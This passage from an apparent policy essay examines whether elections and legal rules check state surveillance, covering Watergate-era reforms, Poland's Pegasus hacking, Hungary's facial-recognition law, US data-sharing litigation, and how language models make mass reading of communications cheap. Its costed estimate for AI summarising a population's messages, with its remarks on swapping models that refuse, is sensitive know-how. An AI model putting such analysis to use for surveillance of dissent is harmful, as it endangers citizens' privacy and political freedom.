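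Congress and the courts forced Nixon out. Senate hearings revealed that he had recorded his own conversations, the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over the tapes, and he resigned in August 1974. Elections helped indirectly by giving the Democrats control of both houses of Congress, which let them call witnesses a Republican majority might not have called. This fits Balkin's view that Congress oversees surveillance properly only when the parties share power.

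### The reforms after 1975

In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists at home. The Senate voted 82 to 4 the next month to set up the investigation that Frank Church chaired. Its findings on King, the NSA and COINTELPRO gave Congress and the executive branch reasons to change the rules:

- In 1976 Edward Levi, the attorney general, restricted the grounds on which the FBI could investigate political groups. Its open domestic security cases fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to a few hundred by the end of 1976.
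- Both houses of Congress created permanent intelligence committees.
- Congress limited future FBI directors to ten years in office. Hoover had served for 48.
- In 1978 Congress passed FISA, which set up the surveillance court.

These reforms are good evidence for relying on institutions. Officials of both parties admitted serious wrongdoing and limited their own powers, and the FBI did far less political spying afterwards. But the reforms came more than a decade after the taps on King, and they restricted use and access while leaving most of the capability alone. The NSA kept its interception systems, so it could start the new surveillance at once when President Bush ignored the 1978 law in 2001.

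### Poland's opposition campaign

Krzysztof Brejza ran the main opposition bloc's campaign in Poland's 2019 parliamentary election. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later found that someone had hacked his phone 33 times between April and October of that year with Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Pegasus can copy messages and switch on a phone's microphone. During the campaign, state television broadcast doctored versions of Brejza's text messages.

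The governing party, Law and Justice, won 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house, four more than it needed for a majority. It beat Brejza's bloc by 16 points, so it would probably have come first without the surveillance, but nobody can say whether it would have kept its majority. Elections are supposed to correct abuses of surveillance, yet this surveillance may have helped the government stay in power.

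Poles learned of the hacking only in December 2021. Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Law and Justice, admitted that the state had bought Pegasus but denied that officials had used it against the opposition for political purposes. The party lost its majority in October 2023, in an election with a record turnout of 74 percent. Voters had many other grievances, so the result is weak evidence of how much they minded the spying.

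Poland's new parliament opened an inquiry in January 2024, and that April the new prosecutor general reported that the authorities had used Pegasus spyware against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. An independent press and a foreign laboratory had already uncovered a handful of cases, but the scale became known only after the change of government.

The Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges Law and Justice had chosen, ruled in September 2024 that the inquiry was unconstitutional. Zbigniew Ziobro, the former justice minister whose ministry had helped to pay for Pegasus, later went to Hungary, where Orbán's government gave him asylum in January 2026. Surveillance law also changed more slowly than the government did. In May 2024, five months after the new government took office, the European Court of Human Rights found that Polish law on secret surveillance violated the right to private life,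 partly because it required telephone companies to store data about all their customers.

### Hungary's facial recognition law

Orbán's government had widened its surveillance powers before it stood for re-election. In March 2025 parliament banned assemblies that broke its 2021 "child protection" law, which restricted showing homosexuality to minors. This allowed police to ban Pride marches. The same act let police use facial recognition for every petty offence, including attending a banned march, rather than only for those that carried a jail sentence. *Act III of 2025 amending Act LV of 2018* (njt.hu, official translation, 2025) makes part of the change by deleting a few words from an older statute. Parliament passed the act in a single day, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*.

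Hungary's facial recognition system compares images with a national register of photographs people supplied for identity documents, so the government didn't need to collect new ones. This is function creep, and a government that still holds elections can evidently bring it about quickly. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee and two other rights groups objected that police could now capture and keep the biometric data of peaceful demonstrators who had done nothing wrong.

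The police banned the Budapest Pride march of June 2025, but organisers estimated that 350,000 to 400,000 people came anyway (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). The police decided not to fine the marchers and pursued organisers instead. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) records that they recommended charges against Budapest's mayor and Géza Buzás-Hábel, an activist who organised a march in Pécs. The law could not stop a crowd of that size, but it could still deter the few people needed to organise a march.

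On 12 April 2026 the Tisza party defeated Orbán's Fidesz and won more than two thirds of the seats in parliament. Its leader, Péter Magyar, became prime minister in May, but he had not campaigned for Pride. While parliament was passing the Pride ban, bne IntelliNews' *Opposition lights smoke flares, sings Soviet anthem in parliament* reported that Magyar was avoiding specific comment, although he had earlier called the measure unconstitutional. Most Fidesz voters and a large majority of inactive voters supported the ban. An election lets voters reject a government as a whole, but a challenger may have good reason to say little about surveillance of an unpopular group.

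In June 2026 the police allowed Pride under the same law they had used to ban it a year earlier. Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, told Czene he suspected that Orbán had ordered the earlier ban and that the change of government explained the difference. Civil society groups were still asking for repeal. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) warned that the provisions still in force could give the authorities a legal basis for harassing marchers.

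On 13 October, parliament removed the child protection law's restrictions on depicting sexual minorities by 139 votes to 51, with Fidesz and the far-right Mi Hazánk opposed. *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (Bayer 2026) reports that human rights advocates welcomed the vote but still saw decisive gaps. The facial recognition rule is in separate statutes on petty offences and on the image register, so the vote takes away one reason for banning a march but does not by itself stop police from using facial recognition for petty offences.

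### What a new majority can and cannot undo

Elections in Poland and Hungary replaced the officials who had ordered or tolerated the surveillance, and their successors quickly changed policy. Changing laws took longer, especially in Poland, where presidents allied with Law and Justice could veto bills. Hungary's new government had enough seats to change any law, including the constitution. Such a majority is unusual, and it would be just as useful to a government with worse intentions. In July, when parliament passed an amendment that made it possible to remove the president, Fidesz called it an unprecedented concentration of power, according to Szabadság's *Elfogadta a magyar Országgyűlés az alaptörvény módosítását* (2026).

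Later elections could not restore Martin Luther King Jr.'s privacy. In 1977 a federal judge ordered the FBI to hand its recordings and transcripts of him to the National Archives, to be kept under seal for fifty years. The Church reforms stopped the FBI from making more such tapes, but the government kept those it had, and the seal expires on 31 January 2027, nearly 59 years after his death.

Elections protect even less against misuse once data has been copied. A new Polish government can close the Pegasus programme, punish the officials responsible and delete the files it finds, but it cannot be sure that nobody kept Brejza's messages, and it cannot make viewers forget the false versions. Any new government also cannot be sure of deleting every copy of an archive that a previous government shared with other agencies, companies or foreign allies.

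In July 2026, Hungary's parliament voted 180 to 0 to publish many of the files that the communist secret police had compiled before 1990 (Népszava, *Elfogadta az Országgyűlés a törvényt az ügynökakták nyilvánosságra hozataláról*, 2026). In September it gave people whom the secret police had watched the right to learn who had informed on them (Ancsy, *Elfogadták az új ügynökakta-szabályozást*, 2026). The surviving files harm these people but also give them evidence, and burning the files in 1990 would have protected the informers too.

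## Whether the rules held in the United States after 2025

In Poland and Hungary, the governing party could rewrite surveillance law or choose the judges who interpreted it. Donald Trump returned to the American presidency in January 2025 under rules he had not written. Congress had passed a law in 1974 to stop the federal government from merging its files on Americans, and within weeks of taking office his administration began trying to merge them. This is the best recent test of premise 3, that rules on data will not hold against a government that abuses its power. The test is unfinished because most of the lawsuits are still going on, and Americans disagree about whether their government is abusing its power.

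### What the Privacy Act forbids

In the 1960s, officials and academics proposed a national data centre that would combine different agencies' records, probably indexed by Social Security number, which nearly every American has. The public was outraged, and the plan died after congressional hearings. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, the federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan (2026) traces the Privacy Act of 1974 to that episode. She quotes a statement, made at the time, that the act would prevent "anything resembling a '1984' personal dossier on a citizen".

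Under the act, a federal agency may not give a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent. An agency that wants to use its records in a new way must publish a notice, tell Congress and give the public 30 days to comment. A 1988 amendment requires a written agreement before agencies match their computer records in bulk. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

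The Privacy Act also has about a dozen exceptions. Staff may see their own agency's records if they need them for their work, and an agency may give records to law enforcement officers who make a specific written request. The most flexible exception lets an agency share a record for a "routine use", meaning one that is "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected" and that the agency has announced in a published notice.

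Judges disagree about what "compatible" means. Some appeals courts require a meaningful overlap between the old purpose and the new one. In a 1993 case, two judges thought it was enough that the new purpose did not conflict with or frustrate the old one. Hardly any new use of a record would fail that test, so an agency could use records for nearly any purpose as long as it announced it.

### DOGE and the Social Security files

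On his first day back in office, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team closely associated with the businessman Elon Musk. Its staff sought access to records across the government. In March 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to share unclassified data more freely so that officials could find waste and fraud. *Privacy under siege* (Pell, 2025) describes press reports of the effort to consolidate the data and considers how the Privacy Act applies to it.

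The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, holds some of the most sensitive files. In March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland barred DOGE staff from seeing records that identified people, because the government had not shown why they needed them. On 6 June the Supreme Court lifted the ban while the lawsuit continued, with three justices dissenting. This was an emergency order, which the court usually issues unsigned and without oral argument (Ballotpedia, *Supreme Court emergency orders related to the Trump administration, 2025*, 2025).

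In January 2026 the Justice Department told the Maryland court that some of its earlier statements had been wrong. DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the SSA had not approved. One staff member had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to find voter fraud and overturn election results in some states, although officials said they had seen no evidence that the group received Social Security data. The Supreme Court had ruled without knowing any of this. As with the NSA's phone records in 2009, the judges found out because the government eventually corrected its own statements.

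### Tax records and immigration enforcement

Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, and for decades the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) assured them it would keep their information confidential. The Privacy Act does not protect these immigrants, but tax law does. In 1976, after Watergate, Congress made everyone's tax information confidential, with a list of exceptions and criminal penalties for officials who break the rules. One exception lets the IRS give someone's address to an agency investigating a crime. The agency's request must include the person's name and address, among other details.

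In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed an agreement to use this exception, and the acting head of the IRS resigned. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that carries out deportations, then asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. In August the IRS gave it addresses for about 47,000 of them.

A federal judge in Washington, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, blocked the transfers that November. She later found that the IRS had broken the law more than 42,000 times by giving out addresses without checking that ICE had supplied an address, as the statute requires.

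Public Citizen's *Court Blocks IRS from Handing Private Taxpayer Information En Masse to ICE* reports that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has since affirmed a preliminary injunction against the transfers, which keeps them blocked while the case continues. In February 2026, in a separate lawsuit, the same court had declined to block the agreement between the two departments. Both rulings can be right, because an agreement may comply with the statute even if the officials who carry it out do not.

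### From benefit checks to voter rolls

The longest dispute concerns the SAVE database (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements). In 1986 Congress ordered an automated system for checking the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for certain public benefits. For almost forty years SAVE mainly searched immigration records. Officials looked up one person at a time, usually by an immigration number, and could rarely confirm the citizenship of anyone born in the United States.

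On 25 March 2025 Trump ordered DHS and the SSA to help states check the citizenship of voters. DHS launched an expanded SAVE on 22 May. A state can now upload its entire voter list, and the D.C. Circuit, in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), describes what happens next:

1. DHS sends the voters' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to the SSA.
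2. The SSA compares them with its own master file and tells DHS whether each item matches, and whether its records show the person as a citizen, foreign-born or dead. If the state supplied only part of a Social Security number, the SSA gives DHS the whole number.
3. DHS may search other federal records if the person does not appear to be a citizen.
4. The state receives an answer, and DHS keeps a record of the check for ten years.

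If SAVE does not confirm that someone is a citizen, DHS tells the state to ask that person for proof. The SSA's citizenship records are often out of date because people who become citizens do not have to tell the agency. One citizen in Virginia tried to correct the record before the November 2025 elections and failed.

DHS knew of these problems. Its internal privacy reviewers wrote in July and September 2025 that the expanded system was "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and warned that it could produce "incomplete or false results". The agencies did not publish the notices required by the act until October and November, more than five months after the launch, by which time they were already defending the system in court.

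The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organisation, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had sued in September 2025. Sooknanan refused to stop the system in November because the plaintiffs had not yet shown irreparable harm. By April 2026 states had used SAVE for some 60 million voter checks. Texas had told some League members who were citizens to prove their citizenship, and had cancelled some of their registrations.

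### Four courts and one database

On 22 June 2026 Sooknanan ruled that the expanded system violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and that the agencies had adopted it arbitrarily. The SSA had collected its data to decide who could work and receive benefits, and she saw no connection between that and checking voter rolls. DHS and the SSA switched off the new functions. Government lawyers objected that use of the system had quickly become widespread (Department of Homeland Security, *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Stay Pending Appeal*, 2026).

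A court in Florida then ordered DHS to switch the new functions back on for four states. Those states had sued in 2024, while Joe Biden was president, complaining that the old SAVE was too limited to be useful. DHS settled with them in November 2025 and promised bulk searches and searches by Social Security number. The judge enforced that promise on 7 July, and the League and EPIC appealed.

The D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 4 September not to pause Sooknanan's ruling. The majority relied on a 1990 provision that makes some Social Security records confidential and did not rule on the Privacy Act. It also noted that the government raised its main arguments about that provision only after losing.

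Judge Gregory Katsas dissented. He thought the 1990 provision did not cover the SSA's core files, which the agency keeps under laws from 1935 and 1972. On the Privacy Act, he argued that the old and new purposes were compatible because both involved establishing eligibility, whether for work, benefits or voting. He accused Sooknanan of defining the original purpose too narrowly. Katsas's description covers almost every reason a government has for keeping records on people, so if the courts adopt it, the exception will allow most of what the Act bans.

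On 25 September, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court paused Sooknanan's ruling. The government may therefore use the expanded system until the appeal and any Supreme Court review are over. Federal law forbids states from removing voters systematically in the 90 days before a federal election, but the majority said that officials could still check individual voters. The three dissenting justices objected that the majority had not considered the harm to citizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

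NPR also reports that the government told the court the expanded SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens. That is about one voter in 2,300, and some of those flagged are citizens. In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged had already proved their citizenship, according to The Washington Times (2026). The government has not released an overall error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 28,635 were registered illegally.

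The government has already put the data to another use. In March 2026 Trump ordered officials to draw on SAVE and other federal records to make lists of the adult citizens in each state. A lower court blocked the order, but in August the Supreme Court let the government go ahead with it in *Trump v. California* (2026). The Court's reason was that the states that sued had not shown a concrete and imminent injury, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026). In late September officials were still working on the lists and facing another lawsuit.

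Courts usually require the person suing to be someone whom the government has harmed or is about to harm. This makes databases hard to challenge early, because officials may have combined the records and begun to use them by the time such a person appears.

### Surveillance after Section 702 lapsed

Congress put an expiry date on Section 702, which lets the NSA collect data from American companies, so that lawmakers would have to reconsider the law regularly. As that date neared in June 2026, CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that people disagreed about what a lapse would mean.

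The surveillance law's expiry has so far had little practical effect. Sledge (2026) explains in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the surveillance court's existing orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. An expiry date is one of the stronger kinds of rule, because officials lose the power unless Congress acts. Even so, this one lets the government keep collecting for nine months without a law in force.

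Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the new members take their seats in January. Some supporters of Section 702, including the Republican senator Mike Rounds, want to renew it before then through the defence bill. Jim Himes, the Democrat who is likely to chair the House Intelligence Committee next year, wants Congress to act this year because he expects the next one to pass "a very different 702", as Baratta reports. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and longtime critic of the programme, opposes renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. Reformers have long wanted a warrant requirement.

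The outgoing Congress has the legal right to renew the law. But the case for relying on institutions depends on voters being able to change surveillance policy, and a renewal now would commit the country just before the newly elected members could vote on it. Himes can reply that few people chose a candidate because of Section 702, and that he and other supporters won elections too.

### The government's case

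Trump promised mass deportations and stricter election rules, and he won the 2024 election. The laws his administration says it is enforcing are much older than his presidency. Federal law already bars noncitizens from voting in federal elections and requires states to keep accurate voter rolls. A 1996 law obliges DHS to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship for any lawful purpose. Katsas asks how states can do their part if the federal government, which controls immigration, will not give them reliable information.

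Sharing records can also prevent waste, because agencies that cannot compare their files may pay benefits to people who have died or do not qualify. More than 1,300 federal, state and local agencies use SAVE, and the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that losing the new functions would slow some checks for housing benefits and commercial driving licences. Denmark and Sweden link many of their public records through a personal identity number, and both are among the world's most secure democracies.

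Officials also see a double standard in the criticism. James Percival, the chief lawyer at DHS, wrote after Sooknanan's ruling that the left was fighting to stop the administration "from solving problems they insist do not exist". If a president had ignored immigration law because enforcing it required data, the people who voted for him would have been disappointed and had reason to call that undemocratic.

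### Misuse, or the result of an election?

Premise 3 is about a government that abuses its power, so it matters whether these new uses of data were abuses or simply policies that the losing side dislikes. EPIC calls the voter checks "mission creep". They plainly are function creep, since the SSA collected its data for another purpose, but function creep can be reasonable, as when a health service uses old billing records to trace a contaminated medicine.

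Misuse could be defined as illegal use. Americans elected both the Congress that passed the Privacy Act and the president who wanted to share the records. Trump's party controlled both houses in 2025, so he could have asked them to change the law. If Sooknanan is right about what the act forbids, Trump claimed the authority of his election to override a law passed by an elected Congress, but if Katsas is right, the act allowed what Trump did. This definition leaves the public waiting for the courts to rule, and a law can itself be oppressive, as the Black Codes were.

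Another answer is that voters can choose a government that checks citizenship more strictly, but their choice doesn't entitle it to remove an eligible citizen from the rolls based on a file it knows is unreliable. Such errors don't make the whole policy illegitimate if officials correct them quickly, but the Virginia voter's failed attempt to fix the record suggests that they sometimes don't.

Immigrants gave the IRS their addresses after it promised to keep them confidential. An election can give a government good reason to change the rules for future tax returns, but it is a weaker reason to use old returns against the people who filed them, since many of them could not vote and would not have provided the information under the new rules.

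Voter rolls raise a further problem because they determine who can vote in the next election. A citizen removed from the rolls cannot vote against the policy that removed them. Few people have been flagged so far, and the Republicans lost the midterms, so there is little sign that SAVE decided who controls Congress. But elections are least able to correct misuse that affects elections, as in Poland's 2019 campaign.

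By these tests, the agreement to help a political group overturn election results was clearly misuse, and the IRS's 42,000 unlawful disclosures were misuse even if the policy behind them was legitimate. The expanded SAVE is harder to classify. Checking voters' citizenship is a legitimate aim, but DHS launched the system without the legally required notice and kept running it after its own staff had warned about the errors. That justifies calling the method an abuse, though a fairly ordinary one that falls far short of persecuting opponents.

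This disagreement is another problem for any plan to delete records once the danger is clear. In the United States, judges disagreed about whether there had been any violation, and millions of voters saw their government doing what it had promised. A rule that took effect only once everyone agreed that the government had become dangerous would not have protected anyone here.

### Which rules held

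People who favour restricting data can fairly say that the rules worked slowly and that officials ignored warnings from their own staff. The expanded SAVE ran for thirteen months before a court stopped it, and the ruling was in force for only 95 days. Even if the League eventually wins, states will already have acted on the results and DHS will have millions of new records. As with Bush's warrantless surveillance, this happened under a president who faced independent judges, a free press and a real election.

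Those who trust institutions can fairly say that the government generally contested rulings in court instead of defying them. DHS and the SSA switched off the new functions of SAVE after they lost in court, and the IRS gave ICE fewer than 4 percent of the addresses ICE wanted before a judge stepped in. The Supreme Court's order was temporary and did not settle whether the system is lawful. The new Congress can hold hearings, tighten the Privacy Act and put conditions on Section 702. None of this shows what would happen if a president refused to obey the Supreme Court, the case Snowden and Binney feared.

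The precise rules held better than the vague ones. Tax law specifies what a request for an address must contain, so a judge could count the violations. The Privacy Act relies on the word "compatible", which let judges read the same facts in opposite ways. Both laws gave even less protection to data the government could buy from a broker, because neither the tax rules nor an agency's original promise applies to it.

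Keeping the files in separate agencies gave little protection. DHS needed the SSA's cooperation, but the same president was in charge of both, and the expanded SAVE was running 58 days after he asked for it. The SSA could not have prevented this by deleting its records, as a city can do with plate scans, because it needs them to pay pensions. A state that pays pensions therefore has to rely on rules about who may use the files.

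## How AI changes what stored data can do

The Social Security files are easy to use because they are sorted, so a clerk can look up a name or match one list against another. Most data about people, such as messages, recordings and case notes, is harder to use because someone has to read or listen to it, and until recently no state had enough people to do that. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, have largely removed that limit.

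### When someone had to read the files

East Germany tried to overcome the limit by hiring. In 1989, the Stasi had 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers for a population of 16.4 million, according to *The Lives of Others*, Jedlitschka's (2012) history of its archive. That is one employee for every 180 people, while the KGB had one for every 595 Soviet citizens. Including informers, roughly one in 59 East Germans worked for the Stasi.

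Even the Stasi had to choose whom to watch. *Postkontrolle*, a Museum für Kommunikation Frankfurt diagram of how the Stasi checked mail, shows staff in post offices picking out letters from people already under surveillance. They opened these with steam or a machine, assessed the contents, copied some and resealed most. They had twelve hours, and if they took much longer they made the postmark illegible. The Stasi's central card file covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans, but some of the files behind the cards had only a few pages. Jedlitschka thinks the regime relied heavily on the myth that the Stasi saw everything.

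Computers could collect large amounts of data long before they could easily make sense of it. James Ball, who reported on Snowden's documents for the *Guardian*, recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the NSA was gathering far more than it could analyse. He thinks existing language models could do that analysis, which would leave policy and budgets as the only limits. He quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar as saying that people still enjoy their liberties "solely on the basis of the good fortune of incompetence".

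### What it costs to read a million people's messages

Published prices allow an estimate of what the analysis would cost. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. If a million people each send 100 messages a day, averaging 15 words, that comes to about 2,000 tokens per person. If instructions and labels add 500 tokens per person, and the model writes a 150-word (200-token) summary of each person's day, it would read 2.5 billion tokens a day and write 200 million.

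GPT-6 Luna, a low-priced model, costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Gemini 4 Neon, a much stronger model, costs $3 and $15, or half that for work that can wait (Google Cloud, *Agent Platform Pricing*).

| | One million people, per day | One million people, per year | 16.4 million people, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
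| GPT-6 Luna | $350 | $128,000 | $2.1 million |
| Gemini 4 Neon, half price | $5,250 | $1.9 million | $31 million |
| Gemini 4 Neon, full price | $10,500 | $3.8 million | $63 million |

A person who spent ten minutes reading someone's messages for the day and writing a note about them could cover 48 people in an eight-hour shift. Covering a million people would take about 21,000 readers working every day of the year. Covering East Germany would have taken about 340,000, nearly four times the Stasi's entire staff. GPT-6 Luna could do the same job for less than $6,000 a day.

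This rough estimate leaves out the cost of storing the messages, checking the results and intercepting the messages in the first place, which is difficult when they are encrypted. Companies also charge for the text a model generates while reasoning, and if that came to 1,000 tokens per person, Luna's daily bill for a million people would rise from $350 to $850. A cheap model would make more mistakes, and a summary would miss irony, private jokes and code words. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, most governments could afford it.

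Computing capacity would not be much of an obstacle either. Google's customers put 100 trillion tokens through Gemini 4 Neon in its first 16 days, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). Summarising each day's messages in a country the size of East Germany would take less than one percent of that average daily volume.

Prices are also falling fast. Until the end of July, GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the previous generation, cost $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, according to VeitB's *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. At those prices, the job that costs $350 with Luna's successor would have cost $3,700.

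### Why old archives become more useful

Suppose the invented city keeps officers' notes, transcripts of emergency calls and letters to the council as well as its plate scans. A hostile government could always have searched these records for a name it already had. Finding everyone who had ever complained about the police would have required people to read them all, which nobody would have bothered to do, so the records were fairly safe. Now the government could use a model to produce that list, with the evidence for each name, in its first week in power.

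AI strengthens premise 4, that inherited records make repression worse. A model could sort people by opinion, which the Dutch registers never recorded. Records that a democracy kept because they were too disorganised to be dangerous are therefore more dangerous now.

Königs argued that officials' access to data could not fully explain why mass surveillance horrifies people, since officials look at so little of the data. This argument is weaker if an AI model reads all of it. He might answer that a program's reading harms nobody until an official sees the result, but officials would then see a summary of everyone, which is more than the Stasi ever had.

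### Fewer people who can refuse

Needing many people to read its files also weakened a regime, because any of them could work slowly, warn someone or talk to a journalist. In 1939 William Austin, the American census director, defeated the plan to open census answers to investigators. Binney and Snowden could describe the NSA's systems because they had worked on them. If a dozen engineers and a language model replace thousands of analysts, far fewer people will be able to obstruct or expose surveillance.

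Models can refuse too if their developers have trained them to, but a model's owner can retrain it, and many capable models are free to download and modify. If one model refuses, a regime can switch to another, which is easier than replacing a police force.

People still make the arrests, though, and the differences between Dutch towns suggest that their attitudes matter a great deal. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the thousands of police and troops the government had assembled did not stop them. The Stasi knew the march was coming. Better analysis would have let it identify the marchers, but someone would still have had to give an order to shoot, and others would have had to obey it.

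### How governments have used AI for political control

The best-known evidence comes from China. In "AI-tocracy", published in 2023, the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched news-based records of local unrest with government purchases of facial recognition software. Local police bought more of the software after unrest. To test whether it reduced later unrest, the economists used changes in the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that usually led to protests produced less unrest in places where the police had already bought more of the software. The companies that won the contracts also later developed more new software, including for commercial customers.

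This is better evidence than most because the weather does not depend on what the police buy. But Chinese news about protests is censored, so the records may miss many of them, and police who bought software may also have improved in other ways. Fewer protests in a city do not show that the regime would have been in danger without the cameras.

In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions despite the surveillance cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Afterwards, stored location data helped police find protesters, and they telephoned or visited people whose phones had been near the demonstrations.

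The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's surveillance still depends mainly on people. He estimates that roughly one person in a hundred is an informer, about the same share as in East Germany. In his account, technology adds to a labour-intensive system the Communist Party had already built, so a government that bought the same software without that organisation would get much less from it.

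In Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combined data from checkpoints, phones and official files and flagged people as suspicious. According to leaked documents, it flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region during one week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training". Investigators could hardly have identified suspects on that scale themselves. The authorities still needed many willing staff, though not to decide whom to suspect. They had advertised about 100,000 security jobs in a year, and they sent officials to live in people's homes.

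In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that seemed to be linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help with a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had used its models to run such a system, so this is evidence only that officials wanted one.

Democracies buy similar tools. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including Flock Safety's plate readers and the IJOP. They found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. These features included police use of administrative data, gaps in regulation, and staff who ignored the rules on human oversight. They had expected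 the features to differ sharply between kinds of regime.

The researchers also found that scattered systems can be as hard to control as central ones, because each agency or company can leave responsibility to another. Flock Safety's shared network is an example. But they studied six systems, chosen partly because enough public information was available, so they could not tell how common such practices are. They also compared the systems' features rather than the harm done with them, which was vastly greater in Xinjiang than any done by Flock Safety's customers.

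### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

If AI can find opponents early and replace reluctant officials, a dictatorship might never fall. The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of this argument in his 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat". He noted that totalitarian regimes had ended either because they lost a war, like Nazi Germany, or because new leaders loosened control, as happened after Stalin and Mao died. He thought technology might prevent the second kind of ending by making secret doubters easier to detect and helping leaders live longer. A world government would prevent the first, because there would be no outside country to defeat it or show its subjects a better life. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last another thousand.

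Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that many people refuse to go beyond a certain point. He wrote that powerful AI could remove that need by running autonomous weapons and by reading the world's communications for signs of dissent, even dissent that nobody had stated openly. Anthropic sells AI and would benefit if democracies raced to adopt it, but Amodei was also arguing for limits on its customers.

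Dictators have usually had more to fear from their own side than from the public. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed about two thirds of them. AI could help a leader watch his generals as well as the public, but whoever runs the system might become the most dangerous insider.

Surveillance also distorts the data it collects. In a 2022 essay, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI can make a dictator's delusions worse, because people who know they are being watched hide what they think, and the models are trained on the resulting data. The regime may then miss the grievance that brings it down. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would make a government competent, but a weaker reason to expect the government to fall, since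 a regime can misunderstand its people for decades and still arrest those who speak up.

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, mostly without modern computers, so a dictatorship can last for decades without AI or an inherited digital archive. This makes Caplan's fear of a lasting dictatorship more plausible, but it also suggests that AI does not determine how long a dictatorship lasts.

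Nobody can test a claim about permanence, and the estimates are guesses. The claim matters mainly to premise 5, because a permanent disaster would justify much larger precautions than one that lasted twelve years.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A month after Amodei's essay, his company, Anthropic, was in open conflict with the American government over mass surveillance. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon did with the model.

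In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", barring it from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to provide its services without the limits.

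In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. He warned that AI could assemble these scattered and individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. If such surveillance was legal, he argued, that was only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI.

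Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal. Ford (2026), in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*, also quotes his promise that "we will not let ANY company dictate the terms". Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by mass surveillance. Tapping Americans' phones in bulk without court approval is generally illegal, but buying their location records and using AI to analyse them may not be.

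On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the two courts reached opposite results:

- In San Francisco, the district judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and that the designation also broke the statute and denied the company a fair process. She noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.
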